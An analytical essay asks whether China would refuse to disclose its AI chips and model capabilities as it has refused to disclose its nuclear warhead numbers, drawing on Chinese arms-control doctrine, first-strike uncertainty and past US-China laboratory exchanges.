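# Would China resist disclosing its AI compute and capabilities as it resisted disclosing its warheads?

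## The question and the argument by analogy

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and has for decades declined to state how many warheads it has or where it keeps them. Researchers who design possible agreements on artificial intelligence now want China and the United States to disclose how many advanced chips each has, what each trains on them, and how the resulting models perform in tests. Several analysts expect Beijing to refuse for the same reason it has refused to disclose its warheads. This is an argument by analogy, so its strength depends on how similar the two cases are.

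The nuclear request is official. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China's entire arsenal has "no limits, no transparency, no declarations, and no controls" (*Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). According to Japan Today, the Chinese delegate repeated that his country would not join new negotiations at this stage. Beijing consistently replies that it has a fraction of the others' warheads, an estimated 600 against about 4,000 each for Russia and the United States. In May, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) still counted China's refusal to discuss stockpile numbers as a barrier to any wide agreement.

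Requests for AI disclosure are mostly proposals so far. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry where owners of AI chips would record which chips they have and where they are. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require its parties to accept continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared clusters. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that Washington and Beijing act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2026, lists declaring compute as one of the steps in that plan.

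The US government says it wants much less. Before the Shenzhen summit of November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an exchange of practices for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, plus a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, but did not include chip counts (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). So the forecast is about how China would respond to a request that Washington has not yet made.

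### What there is to disclose

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, measured in arithmetic operations or in chips. A country's chip holdings are the number, type and location of the advanced AI chips that its firms and agencies own or rent. A training run is the computation, often weeks or months long, that produces a model. Evaluation results measure what the model can do, including its dangerous abilities, and how well its safeguards work. Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the trained parameters so that anyone, including the US government, can run and test the models.

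Export controls here mean the US rules that restrict China's access to advanced chips, the tools for making them, and computing services that use them. These rules affect the whole subject because the US government, which would read a Chinese chip declaration, is also trying to keep the best chips out of China.

Disclosure means giving another government information, in public or in confidence, that it could not reliably get by itself. Commercial satellites have already shown three Chinese missile fields with 320 silos in total, as Wu (2025) notes in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, so Washington would learn little from an official admission that the silos exist. It would learn a great deal if China stated how many of them hold a missile.

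### What makes disclosure cheap or expensive

Some kinds of disclosure demand far more of a government than others, and the largest difference is between disclosing intentions and disclosing capabilities. Transparency of intentions means stating what a capability is for and when its owner would use it, while transparency of capabilities means stating what one has, how much, where it is and how well it works. China's State Council Information Office says in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) that each country should practise nuclear transparency voluntarily and that, under present conditions, openness about intentions and policies has the most practical value. It presents China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first as the most practical measure of all. There is already a similar case in AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military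 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which did not require either side to disclose any figures.

How much a disclosure reveals also depends on how precise it is. A rival could learn the rough scale of a country's chip stock from a national total rounded to the nearest hundred thousand, but it would need a registry to learn who owns the chips and at what addresses.

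Confidentiality helps less here than in many negotiations, where passing figures privately to one government and keeping them from everyone else removes most of the harm of disclosure. The government receiving China's figures would be the rival with the most use for them.

Chinese scholars have a standing objection to reciprocal disclosure, in which both sides reveal the same things. Their weaker-side argument holds that it harms the weaker state more, because it shows a stronger rival which weaknesses to exploit. If they are right, even an equal exchange is a bad deal for the weaker state.

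Declaring a fact is also different from letting someone check it. Verification means checking a declaration without relying on the declarer's word, and it nearly always yields collateral information, which is anything an inspector learns beyond whether the agreed rule is being kept. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) examines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a set size. To confirm that a run stayed under the limit, a monitor might look at chip inventories, network traffic and the workload itself. Daley points out that the monitor could also learn from these checks how fast a state can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do national-security work.

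The last of these dimensions is timing. Notice before an event lets the other side prepare or respond, whereas from a report afterwards it can only learn what happened. Daley's agreement requires advance notice. The alert channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) is for incidents, so most alerts will presumably concern things that have already gone wrong.

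A public pledge about purposes would therefore require China to give up almost nothing, while the draft treaty's continuous inspection of named sites would be near the most demanding by almost every measure. A forecast that treats both as "AI transparency" will be wrong about one of them.

### The argument in four premises

People who want quite different policies have drawn the nuclear parallel. Kimmel, who favours talks, writes that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity rather than negotiating from "behind", and considers this the better guide to the AI race. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues for much tighter export controls. McGuire led AI policy toward China in Biden's National Security Council, and maintains that China's conduct in AI talks is of a piece with its long refusal of substantive arms control. China Books Review's *Before parity* expects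 no credible conversation about controlling AI until Beijing holds comparable capabilities. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. China withheld facts about its warheads because disclosure exposes the weaker side.
2. China is the weaker side in AI.
3. Disclosure about AI would give the United States something it could exploit, as disclosure about warheads would have.
4. Beijing reasons and decides about AI as it did about warheads.

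Therefore China will resist disclosing its compute and its AI capabilities.

The opening premise is about motive, which makes it hard to test. Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a Chinese arms control tradition that was formed by being the weaker party, puts building a force able to retaliate ahead of reassuring anyone, and keeps a high level of secrecy. Alternatively, the Chinese state may keep military matters secret out of habit, whatever its rank. The two explanations lead to different predictions as the arsenal grows. Wu cites estimates of around 260 warheads in 2015 and 600 in 2025, and DiNanno projects more than 1,000 by 2030. If Chinese strategists become confident that their force would survive a first strike and the government still publishes nothing, then weakness was not the main reason for the secrecy. If the reason is habit, China would also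 be secretive about AI, and would remain so even if it took the lead.

McGuire put China eight months behind the United States in AI in spring 2026 and expected it to produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms that year. Chinese firms' holdings are larger than their production because they also buy, rent and smuggle foreign chips. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters on American soil as of May 2025. Evidence against the premise that China is behind would include Chinese models that matched the best American ones on the same tests, release after release, or a comparable supply of chips. One could easily come before the other. If these estimates are right, China has more to hide about its chips than about its models, because it is much further behind in chips.

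The implications of China's weakness are also disputed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, starts from the same fact and concludes that China wants AI arms control, since it would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. This does not quite contradict the forecast, because a government can want limits on the leader and still refuse to disclose its own compute and capabilities. But limits without data are of little use to either side, so a laggard that badly wanted them would have a reason to accept disclosure in exchange.

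The claim that Washington could exploit the information is probably the strongest of the four. An attacker can target a warhead if its location is known, whereas the location of a chip would most likely be used to enforce export controls. McGuire lists the routes by which China gets around them: buying US chips through loopholes, using them remotely through the cloud, smuggling them through third countries, and making chips with US technology. An accurate registry would reveal much about which firms rely on which route. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, sort the possible checks on export compliance by where the chips are, who uses them and for what, and observe that the same mechanisms could help monitor future international agreements. That overlap is convenient for treaty designers, but a Chinese official could see it as a reason not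 to take part.

Even talks may give information away. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials argue for AI safety talks on the grounds that they offer Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* reports that some people in China worry that sharing safety data is a ruse to take the country's technological secrets. The premise that disclosure gives something away would be weaker if Washington already had the information, or if having it would not change anything Washington does. Test results for an open-weight model may meet both conditions.

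The analogy assumes that Beijing treats AI as it treated warheads, and some textual evidence supports this. The State Council Information Office covers nuclear weapons and AI in a single white paper on arms control, where it complains of countries that restrict others' peaceful use of technology in the name of nonproliferation. In July 2026, Xi made a similar complaint about AI, opposing "overstretching the national security concept", as quoted in Jewish World Review. But the National Institute for Public Policy regards AI as a general-purpose capability that does not fit the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control. Daley draws methods from the nuclear record but warns against relying on it for strategy, because some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability, and an AI race may offer neither. *Before parity* casts China in the role of the Soviet Union, which changes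 the forecast, because Moscow eventually exchanged data and accepted inspections. On that model, China's resistance would also end. The clearest evidence against the premise would be Beijing disclosing the kinds of facts about AI that it always withheld about warheads, such as totals or locations. China stating what it wanted in return for its AI data, such as looser chip controls, would also be evidence, because it never did so for its warhead numbers.

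### What would count as resistance

The claim that "China will resist" is too vague to test, but dividing resistance into five grades fixes this. China's conduct includes an example of each grade, or something close to one.

1. Refusal to talk. China gave this answer in Geneva in February 2026, when it declined to join new nuclear negotiations.
2. Talk without data. By McGuire's account, at the one official AI meeting of the Biden years, in 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.
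3. Voluntary partial data. China gave some countries advance notice before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. It chose whom to tell.
4. Reciprocal confidential data. The nearest Chinese case is an agreement with Russia under which the two notify each other of ballistic missile and space rocket launches.
5. Verified data. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention China had received 701 on-site inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial plants, according to the State Council Information Office.

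The claim that Beijing rejects all disclosure is therefore false even without considering AI. The forecast has to specify the kind of information. It holds for that kind if China still refuses to disclose it, or still discusses it without providing data, after the United States has offered the same information in return. Voluntary release of partial data would be an intermediate result. A reciprocal exchange or inspection would refute the forecast for that kind of information.

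Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in dialogues with China to rate twelve possible topics for AI safety talks. They rated only two as more likely than not to be productive: nuclear risk, and using new models to close security holes in open-source software. Seven people from one diplomat's contacts are weak evidence about Beijing, but their ratings give some sense of the mood in Washington.

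The condition about a matching American offer is needed because the United States might well refuse too. Daley notes that if a large enough lead in AI brings a lasting advantage, the leader has no incentive to join a monitoring scheme, whatever the laggard thinks of it. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. American companies have also become more guarded. OpenAI published the architecture, training recipe and data of its GPT-3 model in detail in 2020, and Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* urges the leading firms to return to that norm. If both governments withhold the same facts, nuclear history won't be needed to explain China's refusal.

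## Why China kept its warhead numbers secret

China kept its warhead numbers secret, but it is less clear whether it did so because it was the weaker side. Chinese officials have given several reasons over 35 years, and only some of them relate to weakness.

### The official position

*How China Practices and Thinks About Nuclear Transparency* (Wu, 2016) traces the policy to a working paper that China submitted to the United Nations Disarmament Commission in 1991. China argued that transparency is meant to make the world safer, so no state should have to give up some of its own security for it. It therefore wanted states to agree on specific measures by consultation, as equals, and to contribute voluntarily.

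Two years later Peng Qingyuan, a delegate from China's National People's Congress, expanded this into eight principles at a conference of parliamentarians in New Delhi. One was undiminished security for all countries. Another was that the countries with the largest and most sophisticated arsenals had an obligation, Peng said, to be the first to disclose their arms and where they had deployed them. Peng also wanted each country to choose the measures that suited it, and wanted no country's civilian technology to be harmed.

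Chinese officials have repeated versions of these principles ever since. In Geneva in 2008 and 2009, the Chinese delegation added that transparency in armaments is only a form of confidence-building and does not necessarily bring security. In 2009 Major General Qian Lihua, who ran the defence ministry's foreign affairs office, said that openness about strategic intent mattered more than any other kind. He also said that transparency depends on trust, and that the United States was damaging that trust by selling arms to Taiwan and flying reconnaissance missions off China's coast.

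China's State Council Information Office kept to this position in its November 2025 white paper. It ranked intentions and policies first, and said nuclear transparency should serve "strategic mutual trust" and take full account of each country's security environment. It still expected the countries with the largest arsenals to go first, though in making deep cuts rather than in disclosing data. It cited two white papers on arms control, ten on national defence and six reports under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, all since 1995, as proof of openness. It described the arsenal as the minimum that national security requires. Outsiders can't learn much about numbers from that formula, because two writers in the army's newspaper used it in 2013, when the arsenal was less than half its present size.

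Chinese officials rarely say outright that secrecy protects the weapons, but Fu Cong did in 2020, when he headed the foreign ministry's arms control department. Lo's *American hostility means China can't come clean on its nuclear arsenal* reports Fu's interview with the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Fu said China had to keep "a certain degree of ambiguity in terms of its numbers" for its nuclear strategy to work, especially when the United States was hostile and had 6,000 warheads. He added that China would join arms limitation talks only if Washington committed to reducing its arsenal to a level similar to China's.

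These reasons would stop applying at different times. A bigger and safer arsenal would meet the condition of undiminished security. Trust depends on relations between the two governments, which have no fixed link to the size of any arsenal. The demand that the largest arsenals go first applies until Washington and Moscow have made their cuts. If every measure is voluntary, Beijing never has to publish anything.

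### The weaker-side argument in Chinese writing

Chinese scholars are blunter than the officials. According to Wu's 2016 chapter, many of them have told American counterparts in strategic dialogues that disclosing an exact number would hurt China far more than the United States. They argue that the US arsenal is so large that publishing its size doesn't weaken deterrence, while China's is small and would be easier to destroy if an attacker knew how many weapons it had and where they were. Teng Jianqun rejects a common standard for disclosure because strong and weak countries "cannot possibly be lined up" against one. Most of these scholars conclude that stronger countries should disclose more.

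That version of the weaker-side argument is about surviving an attack. Xu Hui and Han Xiaofeng make a political version, which they call the "dilemma of transparency". In their account, Washington demands openness, the rival becomes suspicious and refuses, and Washington uses the refusal to discredit the rival and contain it more tightly. The United States therefore gains most when the rival refuses. Chen Zhou similarly expects Western governments to keep accusing China, however much it reveals, as long as its power is growing and trust is not. Guo Rui looked for a similar pattern in the press and found that Western media credited China with greater openness about defence when their home countries were on friendly terms with Beijing. Their coverage did not follow actual improvements in openness.

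A nuclear force that could survive an attack would remove China's military reason for secrecy, but not the political one, which lasts as long as the two countries are rivals.

Chinese scholars also defend the official preference for disclosing intentions. They point out that Washington worries about North Korean nuclear weapons but not British ones, and conclude that what matters is whether two countries are hostile. The American analyst Brendan Mulvaney replied in a Chinese journal that armed forces cannot change dramatically in a short time, whereas intentions can change quickly and can mislead. Both arguments have merit, and each side favors the kind of openness that requires it to give up the least. Beijing's main offering, the pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, does little to reassure Washington. Gregory Kulacki observes in the same Carnegie volume that US planners prepare for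 the worst case and so give more weight to threatening Chinese statements than to reassuring ones.

### First-strike uncertainty

How would a number help an attacker? Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, sets out the military reasoning. He starts with assured retaliation, which means that some weapons would survive and be available for a counterattack even after a surprise strike with no warning at all. He lists four ways to get there:

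- build so many weapons that no strike could destroy them all;
- keep at least one very quiet missile submarine on patrol at all times;
- keep missiles in silos on alert and launch them on warning of an attack;
- keep mobile missiles constantly moving at random.

In 2013 China did none of these things. It had about 240 warheads, most of them stored away from its missiles, which were off alert. Its submarines were noisy. Its mobile missiles sat in garrisons in peacetime and needed support vehicles when they moved. The launch unit for one type included six service trucks.

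China relied instead on first-strike uncertainty. An attacker who is not sure of destroying every weapon has to consider the risk of nuclear retaliation, and that doubt may be enough to deter the attack. Wu's first reason for this doubt is that the attacker does not know exactly how many weapons there are or where they are.

In his 2016 chapter, Wu uses this to explain why other nuclear powers can be more open. The United States and Russia each have so many weapons that neither could disarm the other, even if they exchanged numbers and base coordinates and let inspectors in. Britain and France have small arsenals, but each keeps a submarine hidden at sea that an attacker could not find just by knowing how many missiles the country has. By contrast, if an attacker knew exactly how many missiles China had on land, it would know when it had found them all.

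The history of China's DF-3 missiles is probably the best evidence that disclosure would have exposed a weakness. By the mid-1970s China had deployed about 25 of them. They ran on liquid fuel, travelled with a long train of trucks and took four hours to prepare, yet American and Soviet leaders concluded that they could not be sure of destroying every one. According to Wu's 2013 article, Chinese leaders became confident in the force only in the mid-1980s, once the missile troops could launch without outside technical help. For about ten years, then, China's rivals credited it with a deterrent that its own leaders doubted. Wu argues that foreign intelligence could see deployed missiles but could not easily see whether the crews could fire them, so planners assumed they could. If China had honestly disclosed in 1975 how well its missile force worked, it would have lost this advantage, although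 the secret that mattered here was the force's readiness more than its numbers.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much a country can benefit from a rival's doubt about how many missiles it has. Suppose a country has 20 missiles and its rival has located all of them. An attack destroys each missile with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that it destroys all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so the chance that at least one survives is about 0.64.

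Suppose the attacker also thinks there is an even chance that the country has more missiles somewhere else. If it does, at least one will certainly survive. The attacker's estimate of the chance that a missile survives rises to 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.64), or about 0.82. If the country announces that it has exactly 20 missiles, and the attacker believes it, the estimate falls back to 0.64.

Ambiguity raises the chance that at least one missile survives an attack by the probability that hidden missiles exist, multiplied by the probability that the attack destroys every missile the attacker has found. If the attacker has located 300 missiles, the chance of destroying them all is about one in five million, so the country could publish its total with almost no loss of deterrence.

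| Force | Chance that at least one missile survives if the attack destroys each located missile with probability 0.95 | Same, with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 missiles, all located, total known | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 20 located, even chance of others | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| 300 missiles, all located, total known | above 0.999 | 0.95 |

The last column shows that secrecy becomes more valuable to a small force as the attacker improves. At 0.99, ambiguity about numbers more than triples the chance that something survives.

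The model is crude because it assumes that missiles survive or fail independently. An intelligence breakthrough could expose many of them at once, so 300 missiles are less safe than the table suggests. The model also assumes that the attacker believes the declaration, but Washington might not believe an unverified Chinese number.

A declaration could even help deter an attack. If the attacker had found only 15 missiles and the country announced 20, the attacker would learn that it had missed five. But Beijing does not know how many of its missiles Washington has found. Staying vague avoids the risk that an exact number would confirm to the Americans that they had found them all.

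A more serious objection is that China may not need the extra margin. Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, held that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians. Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modelled nuclear exchanges between China and the Soviet Union in 1984 and between China and the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found China's ability to retaliate "far from assured" and inferred that its standard for effective deterrence is very low. If so, China would have little reason to fight over the difference between 0.64 and 0.82. A possible answer is that leaders also want to feel safe, and Healey held that reassuring the Europeans took 95 percent. Like the Europeans, Chinese leaders in the 1970s were still nervous even though their enemies were already deterred.

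### Secrecy about harmless facts

Wu thinks only some facts about the arsenal have to be secret, and in the 2016 chapter he sorts facts by what a rival could do with them. The exact number of weapons and their locations would help an attacker plan a disarming strike. Precise range and accuracy would help other countries design their war plans, and details of trajectory and guidance would help them design countermeasures. Knowing the arsenal's rough size, which he gave as no more than 300 weapons, would not be enough for a disarming strike. Publishing the names of new missiles and reporting their flight tests would help China by showing rivals that it can hit back.

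The military argument for secrecy still allows Beijing to disclose quite a lot. Wu recommended a white paper that would state a ceiling of 300 or 500 warheads, name all of China's nuclear weapons, and announce that the country had stopped producing material for bombs and had no tactical nuclear weapons. Fan Jishe, another Chinese arms control scholar, had proposed a white paper on nuclear policy several years earlier. Yang Chengjun went further and argued that excessive secrecy is a sign of low confidence.

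The government did not take up the suggestion to disclose a ceiling. First-strike uncertainty can explain why Beijing would not give an exact number such as "263", but not why it would not say "fewer than 500".

The most mundane possible explanation is that old secrecy rules stayed in force. After 1949 the new state faced severe threats and classified everything military, which Wu thinks was rational at the time. Many of the rules outlived the threats. American defence secretaries and other senior visitors went to the headquarters of China's missile force between 2005 and 2011, yet its address still appeared on no map. By law even a top-secret document should stay classified for no more than 30 years, but in practice the vast majority stay classified after their term expires. Wu thinks this is because agencies and military departments gain nothing by releasing information. If this is the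 main reason China kept its warhead numbers secret, it could have failed to publish a ceiling simply because nobody had a reason to, even if nobody in Beijing had decided that one would be dangerous.

A closed political culture would have similar effects. Wu regards military transparency as partly a domestic matter, since governments elsewhere open up because laws and citizens force them to. China introduced a disclosure regulation in 2008, and in 2013 the city of Beijing received 16,888 requests under it, but the Ministry of National Defense had published none of the annual reports the regulation requires. Foreigners have sometimes seen more than Chinese citizens have. China opened the destroyer Guangzhou to the Russian public in 2007 but not to the Chinese public until 2010, which suggests that its secrecy is not only meant to hide weaknesses from foreign powers.

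The record supports mistrust and the fear of being shamed better than it supports weakness as reasons for China's secrecy. China was even weaker in the 1980s and 1990s, when relations were good and it let American visitors into its nuclear weapons laboratories, so weakness alone cannot explain the later secrecy. Wu, in his 2025 article on risk reduction, writes that the first Trump administration tried and failed to shame China into negotiations in 2020, and that coercion confirms the Chinese belief that arms control is a political tool. He traces this belief to the test bans. By the time China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, the United States had conducted 1,050 nuclear tests and China 45. As Beijing saw it, the leading nuclear powers finished their own testing and then wrote rules that kept everyone else from catching up. This complaint, that agreements lock in the weaker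 side's inferiority, is different from the complaint that disclosure exposes it.

Another explanation, which China's critics prefer, is that Beijing was hiding a build-up. Wu called this untenable in 2016. A research team at Georgetown University had claimed that China had 3,000 nuclear weapons, and the Russian general Viktor Yesin had put the number at 1,600 to 1,800. In a 2013 article, Wu disputed these figures by calculating how many warheads China could make from its fissile material. China had an estimated 1.8 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium and 16 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. At 4 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium per weapon, the plutonium was enough for 450 warheads and the uranium for 640. After allowing for reserves, Wu estimated that China had 200 to 300 warheads.

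He was right that China was not hiding thousands of warheads, but a large, unannounced expansion soon followed. Zhang (2026) writes in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that the arsenal has more than doubled since 2019. Current estimates of about 600 warheads are well above the 450 that China's estimated plutonium stock would have allowed, so either China had or made more plutonium than outsiders thought, or its warheads use less of it. US officials also accuse China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in 2020, according to The Wire China's *Why China's Nuclear Ambitions are Worrying the World*. In hindsight, the secrecy did cover a build-up, though a smaller and later one than the critics alleged. This is consistent with the weaker-side argument, because a weak country that plans to become stronger has a particular reason to keep quiet until it has done so.

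The explanations overlap, and none covers the whole record. Weakness explains well why Beijing is most secretive about certain facts, above all the locations of its weapons. It explains poorly why China has not declared an upper limit on its warheads, and habit or mistrust is a better explanation for that.

### What happened as the arsenal grew

The growth of the arsenal makes it possible to test some of this. In 2003 Li Bin, a Chinese arms control scholar, predicted that China would become more open about its nuclear weapons, for four reasons that Wu summarises. As the weapons became harder to destroy, their survival would come to depend on doubt about where they were (geographical ambiguity) rather than doubt about how many there were (quantitative ambiguity). Globalisation would open up some commercial fields, the internet would make information easier to share, and commercial satellites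 would make some kinds of concealment pointless.

For a while he seemed to be right. Li (2015), in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons*, listed transparency among the areas of Chinese nuclear policy that had changed most visibly. Wu agreed a year later that openness was steadily improving. China had shown its nuclear missiles in parades since 1984, and from 2009 television commentators identified the missiles by name. Some of the improvement was accidental. The first official confirmation of the DF-41 missile apparently came in 2014, when an environmental monitoring centre in Shaanxi province mentioned it in a work report on its website, which soon went offline.

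Nearly all of this concerned what kinds of weapons China had. China remained officially silent about how many it had, while outside estimates grew. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 600 warheads, with more in production. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) puts the total at 620 and thinks China may be deploying more of them, according to *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026). SIPRI also believes that by January 2026 China had loaded hundreds of missiles into its three northern silo fields and was completing 30 more silos in the eastern mountains, according to *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* (defence-industry.eu, 2026).

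The 2025 white paper was an obvious chance for China to publish more about its arsenal. The Strategist's *Want an explanation for China's nuclear build-up?* found neither a rationale nor an end point for the build-up in it. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thought more detail on the arsenal "was never likely". China did show new nuclear systems at its parade that year, which fits Wu's view that displaying missiles helps deterrence.

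Li's prediction about numbers has failed so far, perhaps partly because China built silos. Li was counting on outsiders not knowing where China's missiles were, which suits mobile missiles. Outsiders already know where the silos are, so for that part of its force China again depends on their not knowing how many missiles there are.

Suppose an attacker strikes all 320 silos and destroys the contents of each with probability 0.95. If only 32 of them hold missiles, the chance that at least one missile survives is about 0.81. If all 320 hold missiles, at least one is practically certain to survive. China would therefore have good reason to hide a low number but much less reason to hide a high one, since disclosing it might even strengthen deterrence. If SIPRI's estimate of hundreds of loaded missiles is right, the original military reason for keeping the total secret has become much weaker.

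This does not quite refute the premise, because a larger force is not always a safer one. Wu reports that China's nuclear establishment still worries about whether its weapons will survive in future, given American work on missile defence and on strikes against nuclear forces. The worry is reasonable. If a defence intercepted 80 percent of the missiles that survived an attack, the chance that at least one out of 300 got through would be 0.95, and if it intercepted 95 percent, the chance would drop to about 0.53. With a good enough defence against them, 300 missiles would be less likely to get one through than 20 missiles facing no defence. Zhang also argues that the size of the arsenal has followed Chinese leaders' judgments about who their main adversary is. If so, they may feel no safer than in 2015, even with more warheads.

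Someone could make this defence of the premise indefinitely, because American technology will keep improving and there will always be some future system for China to worry about. There is also no obvious point at which China would consider its arsenal sufficient. In *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, Cheng (2026) judges that China probably does not aim for parity and will keep strengthening its arsenal as its leaders see the need. Anyone who expects Beijing to open up "once it is secure" should define "secure", preferably in advance.

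In *Keeping Pace with the Times*, Wu (2025) sees China's growing arsenal as a challenge to its secretive arms control tradition. Rust reads him as saying that China might be about to enter a "new era". But Wu does not think growth will be enough to change that tradition. Chinese strategists would first have to believe that their weapons could survive an attack, and then learn to see risk reduction as a shared interest. He wants Washington to help by showing restraint and accepting that each country is vulnerable to the other, but concedes that the mood there is moving the opposite way.

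*Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024) describes an increasingly clear message from Chinese officials that the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before they take on nuclear issues. This is the old principle of trust before transparency. The officials have not been asking for time to build more missiles before they talk, and having more warheads would not meet their condition.

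China may have begun hiding its warhead total because it was embarrassingly small, but it may now also have reason to hide how large the total has become. American strategists are already discussing whether to deploy more warheads to target China's new silos, and a high official number from Beijing would strengthen the case for doing so.

China's secrecy is not unusual. Only three of the nine nuclear-armed states have ever publicly declared the size of their stockpiles, according to SIPRI, and nuclear transparency has been declining overall in recent years. This makes the test less conclusive, since even a confident China might see little reason to disclose more while other states are disclosing less.

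The premise is therefore about half right. Weakness gave China a sound military reason to hide exact numbers and locations while its force was small. But weakness never explained the refusal to give even a rough figure, and it explains less of the silence now than it did in 2015. China may keep resisting disclosure even after it is no longer weak.

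## Where China has accepted inspection and disclosure

China has declined to say how many warheads it has, but it doesn't follow a general rule of secrecy. While withholding that number, it let American weapons scientists into nearly all the laboratories that worked on warheads. It has since received hundreds of inspections under the chemical weapons treaty, hosted stations that detect nuclear tests, and warned other governments of missile launches.

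### Americans in the weapons laboratories

In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) traces the contacts between American and Chinese nuclear scientists to ordinary physics exchanges in the 1970s, when Chinese delegations toured American laboratories. Hecker directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, from 1986 to 1997. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai with close ties to China's weapons programme, arranged many of the Americans' return visits. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, walked through the tunnels at the Lop Nur nuclear test site and took rock samples home for his old colleagues to analyse.

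China also opened weapons facilities to an American intelligence official, Danny Stillman, who ran technical intelligence at Los Alamos. *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* (Reed, 2008) recounts that in 1988 Stillman asked Yang whether China had a reactor that could simulate the burst of radiation from a nuclear explosion. Yang said it did, pointed to its location on a map, and told Stillman to send his résumé and a list of the other weapons facilities he wanted to see. In 1990 Stillman toured the reactor, the explosives test chambers and the new headquarters of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's warheads. Chinese scientists admitted to him that an accident with one of their weapons could cause a nuclear explosion.

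The group that reached Lop Nur that year included three people from American intelligence. One of them, Terry Hawkins, recalls in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Behind the bamboo curtain* (2020) that he tried to measure a test tunnel by counting his steps. The general escorting him noticed, smiled and offered to tell him the length. The distance from the detonation point to the entrance is a clue to a weapon's explosive yield. According to Pan's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*, what the Americans learned about the tunnels later helped the United States estimate Chinese yields more precisely.

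The visits gave away real military information. Wu's 2016 chapter in Carnegie's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* says that China knew this would happen and that some of the visitors were intelligence officers, but allowed the visits because the two countries trusted each other. That explanation fits the 1980s better than 1990, when the Americans made a trip they had been forced to postpone after the Tiananmen Square massacre the year before. The visitors had other explanations. John Hopkins, who led the weapons programme at Los Alamos, thought his hosts wanted to deter the United States by showing how good they were, and says they hinted at questions he should ask. Hawkins adds that China had stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1980, so Americans could no longer see its progress unless China invited them. Both men also thought the Chinese wanted to collaborate. Reed's best guess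 is that scientists who had worked in secret for decades wanted some respect.

Deterrence would explain which sites China showed its visitors. They describe laboratories, reactors and test tunnels, which showed that Chinese weapons worked, but not the missile garrisons or warhead stores that an attacker would most want to find. China also kept some things from its guests. Hecker was visiting the academy in October 1994 when it carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur, and he learned of the test only later.

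By then the two governments were formalizing the exchanges. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes the terms. The scientists met unofficially but under close government oversight. Both sides contributed, the United States sent China no money, and each country protected its secrets. The scientists' main project was a joint demonstration near Beijing of technology for guarding and accounting for nuclear material.

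In 1996 the Americans also proposed analysing seismic signals from mining in both countries. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's nuclear tests, declined because it feared outsiders could use the data to work out the yields of past tests. Yet six years earlier a general had volunteered the length of a tunnel, which also bears on yield. Perhaps the difference was that hosts control what their guests see on a tour, whereas shared data would have let the Americans do their own calculations.

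The United States was also guarded. Hecker reports that the Department of Energy refused when a Chinese delegation asked in 1994 to see the Nevada Test Site in return for the Lop Nur visit. After Stillman wrote up what China had shown him, the CIA objected to about 15 percent of his text, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

### The Cox Report

The exchanges ended in 1999, after a congressional committee under Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen the designs of America's most advanced warheads. China cut off contact with the Energy Department's laboratories, and Congress and US agencies strongly discouraged contact too. A government panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage. But it thought China had more likely used the information to develop its own designs than to copy American ones, and it advised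 against abandoning scientific contacts. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), a paper from Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, replied that elaborate controls had protected American secrets from the start of the exchanges.

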